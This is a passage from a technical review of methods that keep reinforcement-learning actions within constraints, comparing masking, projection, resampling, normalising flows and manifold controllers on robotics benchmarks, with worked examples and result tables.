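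*Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Karunasena et al., 2023) uses resampling when there are too many discrete actions to list efficiently. In its main task, the policy assigns emergency vehicles to city districts. A vehicle may move only to a neighbouring district, and vehicles that work together must stay close to each other. It is easy to check whether one assignment meets these constraints, but a formula for the set of all valid assignments may need exponentially many inequalities.

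IAR-A2C (invalid action rejection with A2C) uses a normalising flow as its policy. This network turns random noise into a sample and can estimate the sample's probability, so it needs no separate output for every action. The method draws a batch of actions, removes the invalid ones, and executes one of the rest at random. In the largest version, it checked 64 actions per step, while masking checked all 1,000. It needed more training steps than masking but converged about ten times faster in real time. Its returns were similar or better, and neither method executed an invalid action.

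This saving depends on $Z$. A batch of 64 contains no valid action about 0.1% of the time at $Z=0.1$, and 53% of the time at $Z=0.01$. Once $Z$ falls below 0.001, resampling takes more checks on average than checking all 1,000 actions. Chen and colleagues say the method's main limitation arises when only a small share of actions is valid.

They also tested the gradient correction. Without it, the number of valid actions in each batch fell rapidly, and the program could crash when none were left. One likely cause is that the advantage estimates were too low on average, which would make the uncorrected update lower $Z$.

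The test does not show whether the exact correction would prevent this. The published algorithm multiplies the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the accepted draws by the number of draws divided by the number accepted. With one valid draw in ten, this makes the correction ten times too large. When advantages are too low, the oversized correction pushes $Z$ up, whereas the exact one would leave $Z$ unchanged, so part of the method's stability may come from this error.

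### Resampling towards a safe policy

Sometimes nobody can check an action before trying it. A laboratory may learn that a proposed protein cannot be produced only after attempting to make it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use acceptance-rejection sampling here to limit how far a new policy $\pi_t$ departs from an older policy $\pi_0$ with an acceptable rate of violations. They draw actions from

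$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the context. If the safe policy gives an action a probability of 1%, the new one gives it 30%, and $\beta=5$, the action's weight is 5% before rescaling. A small $\beta$ gives nearly the safe policy, and a large one nearly the new policy.

The user chooses an acceptable violation rate $\alpha$. The program estimates the violation rate for each $\beta$ from past data, giving more weight to past actions that the new distribution would choose more often. It starts with the smallest $\beta$, raises it step by step, and stops before the estimate exceeds $\alpha$. The estimate includes an allowance for the next, unseen action.

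Acceptance-rejection avoids computing the scaling constant of $\pi^{(\beta)}$, which would require a sum over all possible sequences. Proposals can come from the safe policy, which is more efficient when $\beta$ is below 1, or from the new policy, which is more efficient when $\beta$ is above 1. At $\beta=1$, the acceptance rate equals the overlap between the two policies, so sampling is slow when they overlap little.

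The guarantee is weaker than a feasibility check because it limits only the average violation rate, not the risk of any particular action. The bound on that rate is $\alpha$ plus a term that grows with how much $\beta$ would change if one past observation were different. The guarantee also assumes exact weights for the past data, which require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

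In tests on three regression datasets, the learner chose which examples to train on, and some choices were infeasible. The method kept the violation rate at the target of 20%, and in some cases the prediction error was lower than without control. A harder test used a small language model to improve sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon exceeded 80%. Setting a limit above 60% on this share gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials, but more than half of the proposed sequences could still be infeasible.

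## How can a policy act inside a narrow continuous feasible region without rejection?

When the feasible region is narrow, redrawing until an action is feasible rejects nearly all proposals. A program that has a formula for the region, rather than just a yes/no check, can produce feasible actions directly. It can sample from the policy's distribution truncated to the region by moving from point to point inside it, or it can map the policy's output onto the region so that every output corresponds to a feasible action.

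### Sampling with a random walk

Hit-and-run is a random walk that never leaves the feasible set. It needs a feasible starting point and a way to find where a straight line crosses the set's boundary. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction from the current point.
2. Find the two places where the line in that direction leaves the feasible set.
3. Restrict the policy's density to the segment between them. For a Gaussian policy this gives a one-dimensional truncated normal, which takes a single draw to sample.
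4. Move to the sampled point.

Consecutive points are correlated, so the program takes many steps before it uses a point as an action. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) uses $n^3$ steps for an action with $n$ components, which means 8 steps for two components and 216 for six. This number does not depend on the feasible mass $Z$.

The cubic rate holds only for well-conditioned convex sets, where the smallest ball around the set has a radius at most about $\sqrt n$ times that of the largest ball inside it. A long thin set, such as a strip 2 units long and 0.02 wide, breaks this condition. Half of all directions give a segment shorter than 0.03 units. A segment at least half as long as the strip requires a direction within about 1.1 degrees of the strip's axis, and the chance of drawing one in eight steps is 10%. If the policy is roughly uniform over the strip,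 the walk will often end close to where it began, so the action depends on the starting point.

Rescaling helps if the policy's spread has the same proportions as the strip. If the policy's standard deviation is 1 along the strip and 0.01 across it, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns the strip into a square. A policy with equal spread in both directions gains nothing from this.

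Stolz and colleagues (2025) start the walk only after $M$ ordinary draws have failed. They tested $M=100$ on random Gaussian policies and random polytopes (regions with flat sides) in two to six dimensions. The hybrid avoided the very long waits of pure rejection, and in the lower dimensions it also reduced the median time. It helps less in a narrow region because, at $Z=0.0001$, all 100 draws fail 99% of the time, and the program then has to run the walk as well.

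### The gradient of a truncated policy

Besides samples from the truncated distribution, the update needs their log-probability under it, $\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log Z$. For the standard normal policy with the feasible interval [1, 1.5], the average feasible action is 1.224, so the score, meaning the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the policy's mean, is $a-1.224$. It runs from −0.22 to 0.28, so a good action near 1 lowers the mean and a good action near 1.5 raises it. Without the $Z$ term, the score is $a$, which runs from 1 to 1.5, so every good action raises the mean.

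Exact advantages would cancel this error on average, as in naive masking, but estimated advantages are noisy. The average squared score is 1.52 without the $Z$ term and 0.020 with it. Noise unrelated to the action therefore produces 75 times as much variance in the untruncated update.

Algorithms that reward entropy, such as SAC, have a further problem if they compute the entropy bonus from the original normal distribution, because the bonus then rewards the policy for spreading probability outside the feasible set. Raising the policy's standard deviation from 1 to 10 adds 2.3 to that distribution's entropy, but the entropy of the feasible actions can rise by only 0.016 because they are already almost uniform over the interval.

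In several dimensions, $Z$ is an integral over the feasible set and usually has no closed form. Standard numerical integration needs a number of function evaluations that grows exponentially with the dimension, random sampling needs many points for a small error, and the results of both are hard to differentiate. In 2024, Stolz and colleagues treated $Z$ as a constant and used the score of the untruncated policy.

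For a box, $Z$ is easy to compute if the policy's components are independent, because it is then a product of one-dimensional probabilities with differentiable formulas. In their later method, Stolz and colleagues therefore replace a convex feasible set with a large box inside it or the smallest box around it. The inner box gives a lower bound on $Z$ and the outer box gives an upper bound. A third estimate mixes the two, with weight $1/2^n$ on the upper bound, because a convex set tends to fill less of its outer box as the dimension $n$ grows.

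For example, a standard normal policy in two dimensions has an exact feasible mass of 0.393 on a disc of radius 1 around its mean. The estimate is 0.271 with the inner box, 0.466 with the outer box and 0.320 with the mixture. In tests with random polytopes, the mixture had the lowest median error in every dimension, and the outer box had the highest error in all dimensions above two.

Without these estimates, using untruncated log-probabilities and entropies instead, both PPO and SAC struggled to learn a two-dimensional navigation task and failed on a three-dimensional one. In two dimensions, all three box estimates worked, and the outer box gave the highest returns. In three dimensions, SAC with the outer box did best. The results on a quadrotor task were mixed. When the feasible set was itself a box, exact values did best with PPO and were among the best with SAC, while untruncated values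 failed. But when the feasible set was a polytope, PPO did slightly better with untruncated values than with any of the box estimates.

The outer box's success is surprising given its larger errors. Stolz and colleagues suggest that tiny values of $Z$ cause numerical problems and that overestimating $Z$ avoids them. A more accurate $Z$ also doesn't necessarily give a more accurate gradient, because multiplying $Z$ by a constant factor doesn't change $\nabla\log Z$.

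SAC's policy update also depends on how a sampled action changes with the policy's parameters. Stolz and colleagues write the action as $a=\mu+L\varepsilon$, where $L$ describes the policy's spread and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise restricted to a shifted and rescaled copy of the feasible set. This copy changes with the parameters, so the distribution of $\varepsilon$ does too. If the update treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, it calculates that raising the mean by 0.1 in the interval example raises every action by 0.1. The actions must stay inside the interval, so their average actually rises by only 0.002. The single-draw formula for one-dimensional intervals avoids this error because its random number has the same distribution for all parameters.

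During evaluation, the program takes the most likely feasible action instead of drawing one at random. For a Gaussian with independent components and a convex feasible set, this action is the projection of the mean onto the set, with the distance along each component divided by that component's standard deviation. In the interval example, this action is 1, although the average action in training was 1.22. A policy trained with truncation can therefore act on the boundary once its randomness is switched off.

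### Ray and generator masks

A map from the whole action space onto the feasible set avoids both the random walk and the computation of $Z$. The ray mask of Stolz and colleagues shrinks each action towards the centre $c$ of the feasible set:

$$a'=c+\frac{\lambda_F(a)}{\lambda_A(a)}\,(a-c).$$

Here $\lambda_F(a)$ and $\lambda_A(a)$ are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $a$, to the edges of the feasible set and the full action space. Suppose actions range from −3 to 3 and the feasible interval is [1, 1.5]. The centre $c$ is 1.25, and an action of 0 becomes $1.25-\tfrac{0.25}{4.25}\times1.25=1.18$. An action of 2 becomes 1.36. Actions that are already feasible also move, so 1.4 becomes 1.27.

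The ray mask works for any convex set whose centre and boundary points the program can compute. Different proposals lead to different actions, so the mask causes no aliasing. The map changes the density of the actions by a factor that does not depend on the policy's parameters, so the ordinary score of the original draw, combined with the advantage of the executed action, gives the correct policy gradient. For a deterministic policy, the gradient passes through the map and shrinks in proportion. On the left side of the example, it shrinks to 6% of its original size.

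The generator mask applies to zonotopes, which are shapes made by adding line segments together. A zonotope contains all points $c+G\beta$ for which every component of $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1, and the columns of the matrix $G$ are its segments, or generators. The policy outputs $\beta$ and the system executes

$$a=c+G\beta .$$

The shape can change from state to state, but the number of generators must stay fixed because it sets the size of the network's output. If $\beta$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $a$ is also Gaussian, and its score with respect to $\mu$ is $G^\top(G\Sigma G^\top)^{-1}(a-c-G\mu)$. If $G$ is square and invertible, this equals the score of $\beta$.

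With more generators than action components, several values of $\beta$ give the same action. If $a=\beta_1+\beta_2$, then $\beta=(1, 0)$ and $\beta=(0, 1)$ both give $a=1$. For a standard normal policy, the usual scores would be (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively, while the exact score is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. The exact score thus removes noise that cannot affect the action. However, a Gaussian $\beta$ can fall outside its permitted range, so the program must also confine it, for example by clipping, and the formula does not account for that step.

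Stolz and colleagues tested these maps with PPO and ten random seeds. In the Seeker task, an agent had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. In the quadrotor tasks, it had to hold a drone steady. In Walker2D, a walking robot had a limit on its total motor output. The table gives the average returns, and the computing time in Walker2D relative to PPO without a mask.

| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D | Relative time |
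|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Random feasible replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 | 2.5 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 | 2.7 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 | 1.6 |
| Truncated distribution with hit-and-run | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run | about 170 |

The masks clearly beat random replacement in Seeker and Walker2D but not in the quadrotor tasks. The size of the feasible set does not explain this pattern, because it averaged 70% of the action space in Seeker, 28% and 25% in the quadrotor tasks, and 8% in Walker2D. The unmasked result in Walker2D is low because each episode ended at the first violation. PPO without the limit scored slightly higher than the ray mask but violated the limit almost all the time.

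The ray mask's lead over the generator mask in Walker2D is uncertain, because the standard deviations were 993 and 703. The lead may also depend on how the feasible set is represented. The zonotope had 36 generators, so with the generator mask the policy had to choose 36 numbers to control six motors. In early tests with 12 generators, which covered less of the feasible set, the generator mask did better than the ray mask.

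### Radial squashing

Rate limits on motors confine each command to a box around the previous one. The map $a=c+R\,u/\sqrt{1+\lVert u\rVert^2}$ sends any network output $u$ into a ball of radius $R$ centered at $c$. But for the ball to fit inside the box, its radius can't exceed the tightest limit. With six joints, three limited to changes of 0.2 and three to 0.5, the largest such ball covers only 0.5% of the box's volume.

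*Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* applies the map to each joint separately:

$$a_i=a_i^{\text{prev}}+R_i\,\frac{u_i}{\sqrt{1+u_i^2}} .$$

The radius $R_i$ is the joint's rate limit or the remaining distance to its position limit, whichever is smaller. This method, DD-SRad, covers the whole box except its edges and guarantees that both limits hold at every step without a solver. It handles only boxes, so it cannot represent a limit on the joints' combined power.

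The derivative of each action with respect to its own output is $R_i/(1+u_i^2)^{3/2}$, which is never zero but becomes small near the edge of the box. At $u_i=3$, the joint uses 95% of its permitted change and the derivative is 3% of its maximum. A penalty on $\lVert u\rVert^2$ keeps the outputs from growing further, but it also makes it harder to learn a policy whose best actions lie at the limits.

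With SAC on HalfCheetah, which had the six limits above, DD-SRad averaged a return of 4,290 over five seeds. Clipping each joint to its range gave 3,796, and the map onto a ball gave 1,432. Replacing the squashing function with tanh, another smooth function with limits at −1 and 1, gave 4,205. DD-SRad had the highest mean in all eight combinations of robot and algorithm, but its lead over tanh was often smaller than the variation between seeds. In a more detailed simulation of the Unitree H1 humanoid on rough ground, the robot fell in 49% of episodes with DD-SRad, 59% with tanh, 70% with clipping and 100% with the ball map.

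The paper attributes DD-SRad's advantage over tanh to a derivative that falls more slowly as the network output $u$ grows. This holds when the two are compared at the same output, but at the same action tanh has the larger derivative. If $x$ is the fraction of the permitted change that the joint uses, the derivatives are proportional to $(1-x^2)^{3/2}$ for DD-SRad and $1-x^2$ for tanh, so at 95% of the limit tanh passes on about three times as much of the gradient. The large gains over the ball come from covering the box, but the cause of the smaller gains over tanh is unclear.

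### Learned maps

For irregular sets, a neural network can learn the map. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2023), in *FlowPG*, use a normalising flow, which is a sequence of invertible layers. The policy outputs a point $z$ in the cube from −1 to 1, and the flow turns it into an action that should be feasible in state $s$. In two dimensions, one layer has the form

$$x_1=z_1,\qquad x_2=\big(z_2-t(z_1,s)\big)\,e^{-k(z_1,s)},$$

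where $t$ and $k$ are neural networks. Other layers can change $x_1$ in the same way.

A single layer can describe a narrow curved band. With $t=-100z_1^2$ and $e^{-k}=0.01$, the second component is $x_2=x_1^2+0.01z_2$, which always lies within 0.01 of the curve $x_2=x_1^2$. Uniform draws from the square would hit this band about 1% of the time. The derivative of the map is invertible everywhere, so no direction of the critic's gradient disappears. However, the gradient across the band shrinks by a factor of 100, because a change in $z_2$ moves the action only 0.01 times as far.

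FlowPG trains the flow on examples of feasible actions before reinforcement learning begins. Rejection sampling was inefficient because only 4.7% of draws were feasible in HalfCheetah and even fewer in Reacher, so Brahmanage and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving through the feasible set and treats the boundary as a wall. It produced a million examples in at most five minutes, all of them feasible in these two tasks.

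The flow was evaluated on accuracy, which is the share of random points in the cube that it maps to feasible actions, and on recall, which is the share of feasible actions that it can produce.

| Task | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 99.98% | 97.9% |
| HalfCheetah | 97.3% | 78.0% |
| Hopper | 87.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2D | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Bike sharing, 5 stations | 85.6% | 82.4% |

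Low accuracy means the program still needs projection as a fallback. Low recall is harder to notice, because the policy cannot reach part of the feasible set (about a fifth of it in HalfCheetah) while the flow stays fixed. Even so, FlowPG's returns were similar to those of Frank-Wolfe updates in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, and better in Reacher and bike sharing. It also trained two to three times as fast.

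The successor, CV-Flows, needs no feasible examples. Brahmanage and colleagues define the violation $\mathrm{CV}(a,s)$ as the total amount by which an action exceeds its limits. They draw $z$ from a standard normal distribution and train the flow $f$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,\mathrm{CV}(f(z,s),s)-\log|\det J_f(z,s)|\big],$$

where $J_f$ is the matrix of derivatives of the flow with respect to $z$ and $\lambda=1000$. The first term pushes actions into the feasible set. On its own, it would allow the flow to map every $z$ to nearly the same safe action. The second term rewards the flow for spreading the actions out.

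The critic in CV-Flows learns the value of $z$ instead of the value of the executed action, so the policy update need not differentiate the flow. The next table gives the percentage of training steps on which the proposed action was infeasible and needed projection. "Projection" means SAC with projection and a violation penalty.

| Task | Projection | Frank-Wolfe | FlowPG | CV-Flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
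| Reacher, non-convex limits | 97.0 | 95.5 | 24.8 | 0.01 |
| Hopper, non-convex limits | 77.7 | 74.9 | 32.3 | 2.2 |
| Reacher, limit on the action's length | 16.5 | 22.7 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 46.7 | 9.7 | 61.1 | 5.0 |

CV-Flows achieved returns comparable to those of projection. In the non-convex tasks, it also ran about ten times as fast as projection and at least twice as fast as FlowPG.

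The formula for the limits matters as much as the flow. In two spaceship tasks where the program had to learn from data how actions affected safety, 11% to 12% of training episodes with CV-Flows ended in a violation despite the projection step.

### Equality constraints

Most of these methods fail under an equality constraint because the feasible set has zero volume. An invertible flow cannot map a solid cube onto a surface, so CV-Flows counts an equality as satisfied if it holds within a small margin. Hit-and-run sampling gets stuck because a line in a random direction leaves the surface immediately.

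If the equality is linear, the policy can satisfy it by choosing all but one of the variables and computing the last from the rest. Suppose five bike stations must hold exactly 150 bikes, with at most 35 at each. The policy can choose four of the numbers, and the fifth is whatever remains. The capacity limits become inequalities on the four chosen numbers. If bikes are divisible, four numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 35 are feasible 1.1% of the time. The feasible region is convex, so hit-and-run, the ray mask or a flow can generate actions inside it.

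FlowPG keeps all five outputs and gets its training examples from a decision diagram. It writes each number of bikes in binary, builds a diagram of every combination of digits that satisfies the constraints, and draws allocations uniformly from it. All the training examples therefore satisfy the constraints exactly, but the flow's output satisfies them only approximately.

When the feasible region is a curved surface, a policy can choose among velocities tangent to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) analyses one such method, ATACOM. Suppose a robot's hand must stay at distance 1 from a pivot. At position $(x_1,x_2)$ relative to the pivot, the permitted velocities are multiples of $(-x_2,x_1)$, so the policy chooses only one number. A straight step of length 0.1 in this direction increases the distance to about 1.005, so the controller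 must also pull the hand back.

ATACOM handles limits on the state in the same framework. It turns the limit $h(x)\ge0$ into an equality by adding a slack variable $m\ge0$ that must equal $h(x)$. The slack changes at the rate $\alpha(m)\,v$, where $v$ is an extra action and $\alpha(0)=0$. The controller computes

$$\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}=-J^{+}\psi-\lambda J^{+}e+B\,w .$$

$w$ is the policy's output, $e$ is the current error in the equalities, and $\psi$ is the rate at which that error would change without any action. The matrix $J$ describes how the actions affect this rate, and $J^+$ is its pseudoinverse. The first term cancels the drift $\psi$, and the second corrects existing errors. The columns of $B$ are directions that leave the equalities unchanged, so $JB=0$ and the policy can choose any $w$.

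For the earlier system $\dot x=u$ with a wall at $x=1$, this gives $u=\alpha w/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha(m)=e^{4m}-1$, an output of $w=1$ produces a speed of 0.44 at $x=0.9$ and 0.04 at $x=0.99$. The action is never rejected or projected, but its effect shrinks near the wall.

The same factor also slows movement away from the wall, where an output of −1 at $x=0.9$ gives a speed of −0.44. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this unnecessary restriction. Its controller first compensates for drift, then checks whether the policy's action would move the system towards each limit. It ignores limits the system is moving away from, so the output of −1 now gives a speed of almost −1. An equality constraint has no safe side, so this change does not affect it.

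In simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks with 15 random seeds, the directional version learned faster than the original. It had somewhat more violations at the start of training and similar or fewer later on, all close to zero. The guarantee assumes a perfect model and a basis $B$ that does not reverse the meaning of the policy's actions.

The original method has also worked on a real robot. Liu and colleagues trained an air hockey policy that scored on 87% of shots in simulation but only 12% on the physical table. After 3,000 more episodes on the real robot over about 24 hours, it scored on 71%, and the largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero.

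ATACOM can keep a policy within its constraints only when a feasible action exists. The system needs at least as many independent actions as there are constraints at their boundary, and its motors must be strong enough to carry out the resulting action. With ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns at up to the robot's own top speed, a hand-written controller with ATACOM reached its target without a collision in only 90% of runs, even though it knew the obstacles' exact velocities. Liu and colleagues attribute the collisions to moments when several constraints applied and no action could satisfy them all.

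Some surfaces also have no smooth choice of $B$. By the hairy ball theorem, every continuous tangent vector field on a sphere is zero somewhere. The meaning of at least one of the policy's outputs must therefore change abruptly somewhere on the sphere, which makes the policy harder to learn even though every action still follows the surface.

### Regions that split into pieces

A feasible set of actions can have separate pieces. For example, a car close to an obstacle may be able to steer left or right but not go straight ahead. A ray from a single centre can then leave the feasible set and enter it again, so the ray mask has no single boundary distance to use.

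A flow is a continuous map, so it turns a connected space into a connected set. If the feasible region has separate pieces, the flow must either leave out a piece or place some actions in the gap. The CV-Flows objective can favour leaving one out. With two equal pieces, covering only one raises the loss by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while placing 1% of the actions in the gap, with an average violation of 0.1, raises it by 1.

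If the feasible region is a union of known, disjoint boxes, a program can sample exactly from the policy's distribution truncated to that region. Stolz and colleagues choose a box with probability proportional to the policy's mass on it, then draw within that box. Other shapes must be approximated by many boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. If box $i$ holds a share $w_i$ of the policy's mass on the region, and the distribution within it has entropy $H_i$, then the truncated distribution has entropy $-\sum_i w_i\log w_i+\sum_i w_iH_i$. The paper's formula omits the weights in the second sum, which affects any algorithm that uses an entropy bonus.

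Exact sampling does not ensure that the policy explores every part of the feasible region. Suppose the feasible intervals are [−1.5, −1] and [1, 1.5], and a Gaussian policy has its mean at −1.25. With a standard deviation of 1, about 4.5% of its feasible actions come from the right-hand interval. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically none do, so the policy has almost no chance to learn whether that interval is better. A separate discrete choice between the intervals would let the policy keep trying both, and Stolz and colleagues suggest such hybrid methods as future work.

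With ATACOM, the robot moves through the state space continuously. If the safe states form two separate regions, the robot stays in the one where it starts, because any continuous path to the other would pass through unsafe states.

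## What do direct comparisons in control tasks show?

Most results so far come from papers that test a new method against a few baselines. Some studies run several mechanisms on the same tasks under the same limits. Their rankings differ, partly because a mechanism's performance depends on which action the program learns from after a correction.

### Replacement, projection and masking with one safe set

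Krasowski and colleagues compared the three mechanisms on two simulated tasks. One was to balance an inverted pendulum. The other was to keep a quadrotor, which could move only in a vertical plane, hovering at a fixed point under random disturbances. For each task, they computed one control-invariant set and used it with all three mechanisms to decide which actions were safe.

The comparison covered five algorithm variants, each trained with ten random seeds: TD3, SAC, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. All three mechanisms kept both systems safe throughout. On the pendulum, almost every combination ended with nearly the same reward, so most of the evidence comes from the quadrotor. The table gives the average reward after training for agents that learned from their own proposals without a penalty. Values closer to zero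 are better.

| Algorithm | Random safe replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Averaged over these four algorithms, replacement scored −0.19, and projection and masking both scored −0.25. With SAC, replacement also beat projection, at −0.15 against −0.20. But projection did best with continuous PPO and masking did best with TD3, so the overall ranking does not hold for every algorithm.

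Without any mechanism, TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94% to 96% after training. Discrete PPO without a mechanism had violations during training but none afterwards, and its reward of −0.11 was slightly better than its reward with any mechanism in the table.

Replacement also changed fewer of the trained policy's actions, between 0% and 23% depending on the algorithm, compared with 12% to 52% for projection. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projecting an action to the edge of the safe set often left few safe actions at the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row left the quadrotor with very little room. A random safe action usually lies further inside the set. Random replacement also gives the policy a reason to propose any safe action that is better than average, because every unsafe proposal yields the average value of the safe actions. Under projection,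 an unsafe proposal can yield as much as the best safe action if that action is on the edge.

The choice of replacement action also affects performance. A random safe action did better than a failsafe controller with TD3, SAC and discrete PPO, but worse with continuous PPO (−0.39, against −0.27 for the failsafe controller). Ceusters and colleagues found that the failsafe controller did better in earlier work on energy management. A failsafe controller is also simpler to provide, since it needs only one safe action per state.

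### Which action to learn from

Suppose the policy proposes $u$, the system executes $a'$ instead, and the environment returns a reward $r$. The program can store this experience in four ways, which Krasowski and colleagues call learning tuples.

| Learning tuple | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $u$ | $r$ |
| Adaption penalty | $u$ | $r-K$ |
| Safe action | $a'$ | $r$ |
| Both | $u$ and $a'$, as two entries | $r-K$ for $u$, $r$ for $a'$ |

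All four store the state that actually followed. With a discrete mask, the policy can propose only safe actions, so $u$ and $a'$ are the same.

Off-policy algorithms such as TD3, SAC and DQN can learn from actions that another policy chose. For them, the safe action tuple is a correct example of what happens after $a'$. PPO is on-policy, so its update assumes that the current policy drew the stored actions. In the example with a standard normal policy and the feasible interval [1, 1.5], random replacement produces most of the executed actions. Only about 9% of the executed actions near 1.25 came from the policy itself, but PPO would treat all of them as the policy's own.

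The quadrotor results show this difference. The table averages the rewards after training over the two PPO variants and over the three off-policy algorithms.

| Algorithms and mechanism | Naive | Adaption penalty | Safe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, random replacement | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.43 | −0.37 |
| PPO, projection | −0.33 | −0.29 | −0.44 | −0.37 |
| Off-policy, random replacement | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
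| Off-policy, projection | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Learning from executed actions clearly hurt PPO. On the pendulum, it lowered the reward of continuous PPO with projection from −0.06 to −1.14. For the off-policy algorithms, the choice of training tuple made a difference of at most 0.03.

The penalty tuple did best overall because it stores the action the policy drew, which PPO needs, and gives unsafe proposals a lower reward. The naive tuple does not lower the reward when the correction hides the consequences of an unsafe proposal. A constant penalty was enough in these tasks. Most of the gain came from PPO, so the result is weaker evidence about off-policy training.

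### Limits of the ranking

The three mechanisms shared a set of safe states, but the continuous mask could not use all the safe actions. It rescaled the policy's output to a box with the same centre as the full action range. If actions range from −1 to 1 and the safe ones from −0.2 to 1, the largest safe box with that centre is [−0.2, 0.2], a third of the safe interval. If the safe actions range from 0.1 to 1, no safe box has that centre. Masking's scores with continuous actions therefore depend partly on this particular mask and partly on masking in general.

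Stolz and colleagues (2024) found that even boxes without a fixed centre often failed on their version of the quadrotor, where the two actions jointly determine lift and rotation. Their masks for general convex sets, described in the previous section, clearly beat random replacement on two of four tasks.

In both of Krasowski and colleagues' tasks, the target state was also well inside the safe set, so a policy that stayed away from the edge was both safer and better rewarded. A penalty on unsafe proposals helps in such tasks because it pushes the policy away from the edge. When the best action is on the edge, random replacement loses its advantage over projection. If the safe actions are those in the interval [1, 1.5] and the best is 1, projection changes every lower proposal to 1, while a random replacement misses it by 0.25 on average. A penalty can also make the policy too cautious, as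 it did in Markgraf and colleagues' energy task.

Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks. The pendulum has one action component and the quadrotor has two, so it is easy to draw a random safe action.

### Thirteen algorithms under limits on motors

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 versions of TD3 and SAC on four simulated robots, using 13 settings, one of which had no added constraint. Some constraints limited the length of the action vector, and others limited the motors' total power, which is the sum of each joint's torque times its speed. Each combination was run with ten random seeds, and the final score came from the best version of the policy saved during the run.

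Most versions used projection to the closest point, with different rules for training the actor and critic. Others moved the proposal towards a central point of the feasible set. $\alpha$-projection moves an infeasible action in a straight line towards the centre until it reaches the feasible set, and leaves feasible actions unchanged. Proposals in different directions from the centre therefore lead to different actions. For the constraint $a_1+a_2\le1$ with the origin as centre, $\alpha$-projection sends (2, 1) to (0.67, 0.33), whereas the closest feasible point is (1, 0). Radial squashing is a smooth variant that also moves feasible actions, as the ray mask does.

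The table shows average returns for five of the settings. All columns except the last use TD3. For projection, "executed" and "proposed" indicate which action the critic learned from.

| Robot and limit | Executed | Proposed, with penalty | Frank-Wolfe | α-projection | Radial squashing | SAC, proposed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, action length | −4.7 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 18.5 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
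| HalfCheetah, total power | 6,062 | 8,475 | 6,213 | 9,165 | 8,736 | 9,973 |
| Hopper, two limits | 987 | 3,261 | 1,785 | 3,260 | 3,251 | 2,992 |
| Walker2d, positive power only | 1,479 | 4,898 | 4,454 | 4,071 | 4,341 | 4,595 |
| Walker2d, two limits | 856 | 4,102 | 3,408 | 3,377 | 3,467 | 4,127 |

Training the critic on proposals is simple but performed well. SAC trained this way, with or without a penalty, ranked in the top three in most settings, and Kasaura and colleagues recommend it as a first choice.

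Training the critic on executed actions failed badly in several settings, probably because the critic had no data on infeasible proposals, as in the baselines of Lin and colleagues. On Reacher, this version failed under the tight limit on action length but did as well as the others under the loosest power limit. Sending the gradient through a differentiable projection layer also solved the problem, with a return of 19.1 under the length limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the critic on the executed action. These results add the condition that the actor's update must also account for the projection, unless proposals stay close to the feasible set.

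The penalty raised the average return in 10 of the 12 constrained settings with TD3 and in 9 of 12 with SAC. Many of the gains were smaller than the variation between seeds, and in one Reacher setting the penalty lowered SAC's return from 18.8 to 15.8. Overall, the results still support the penalty tuple in tasks where the limits were largely unrelated to the goal.

The HalfCheetah result also shows how much a ranking depends on the baseline. In the original experiments by Lin and colleagues, Frank-Wolfe updates achieved more than twice the return of the baseline, projection with a penalty, under this limit. Their return was similar in the benchmark, but the baseline now did better because it used a critic trained on proposals and TD3 instead of DDPG.

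Radial squashing worked well with TD3, but with SAC it had a return of −2.3 in one Reacher setting where most methods scored about 18. Kasaura and colleagues could not explain this failure.

### Later comparisons

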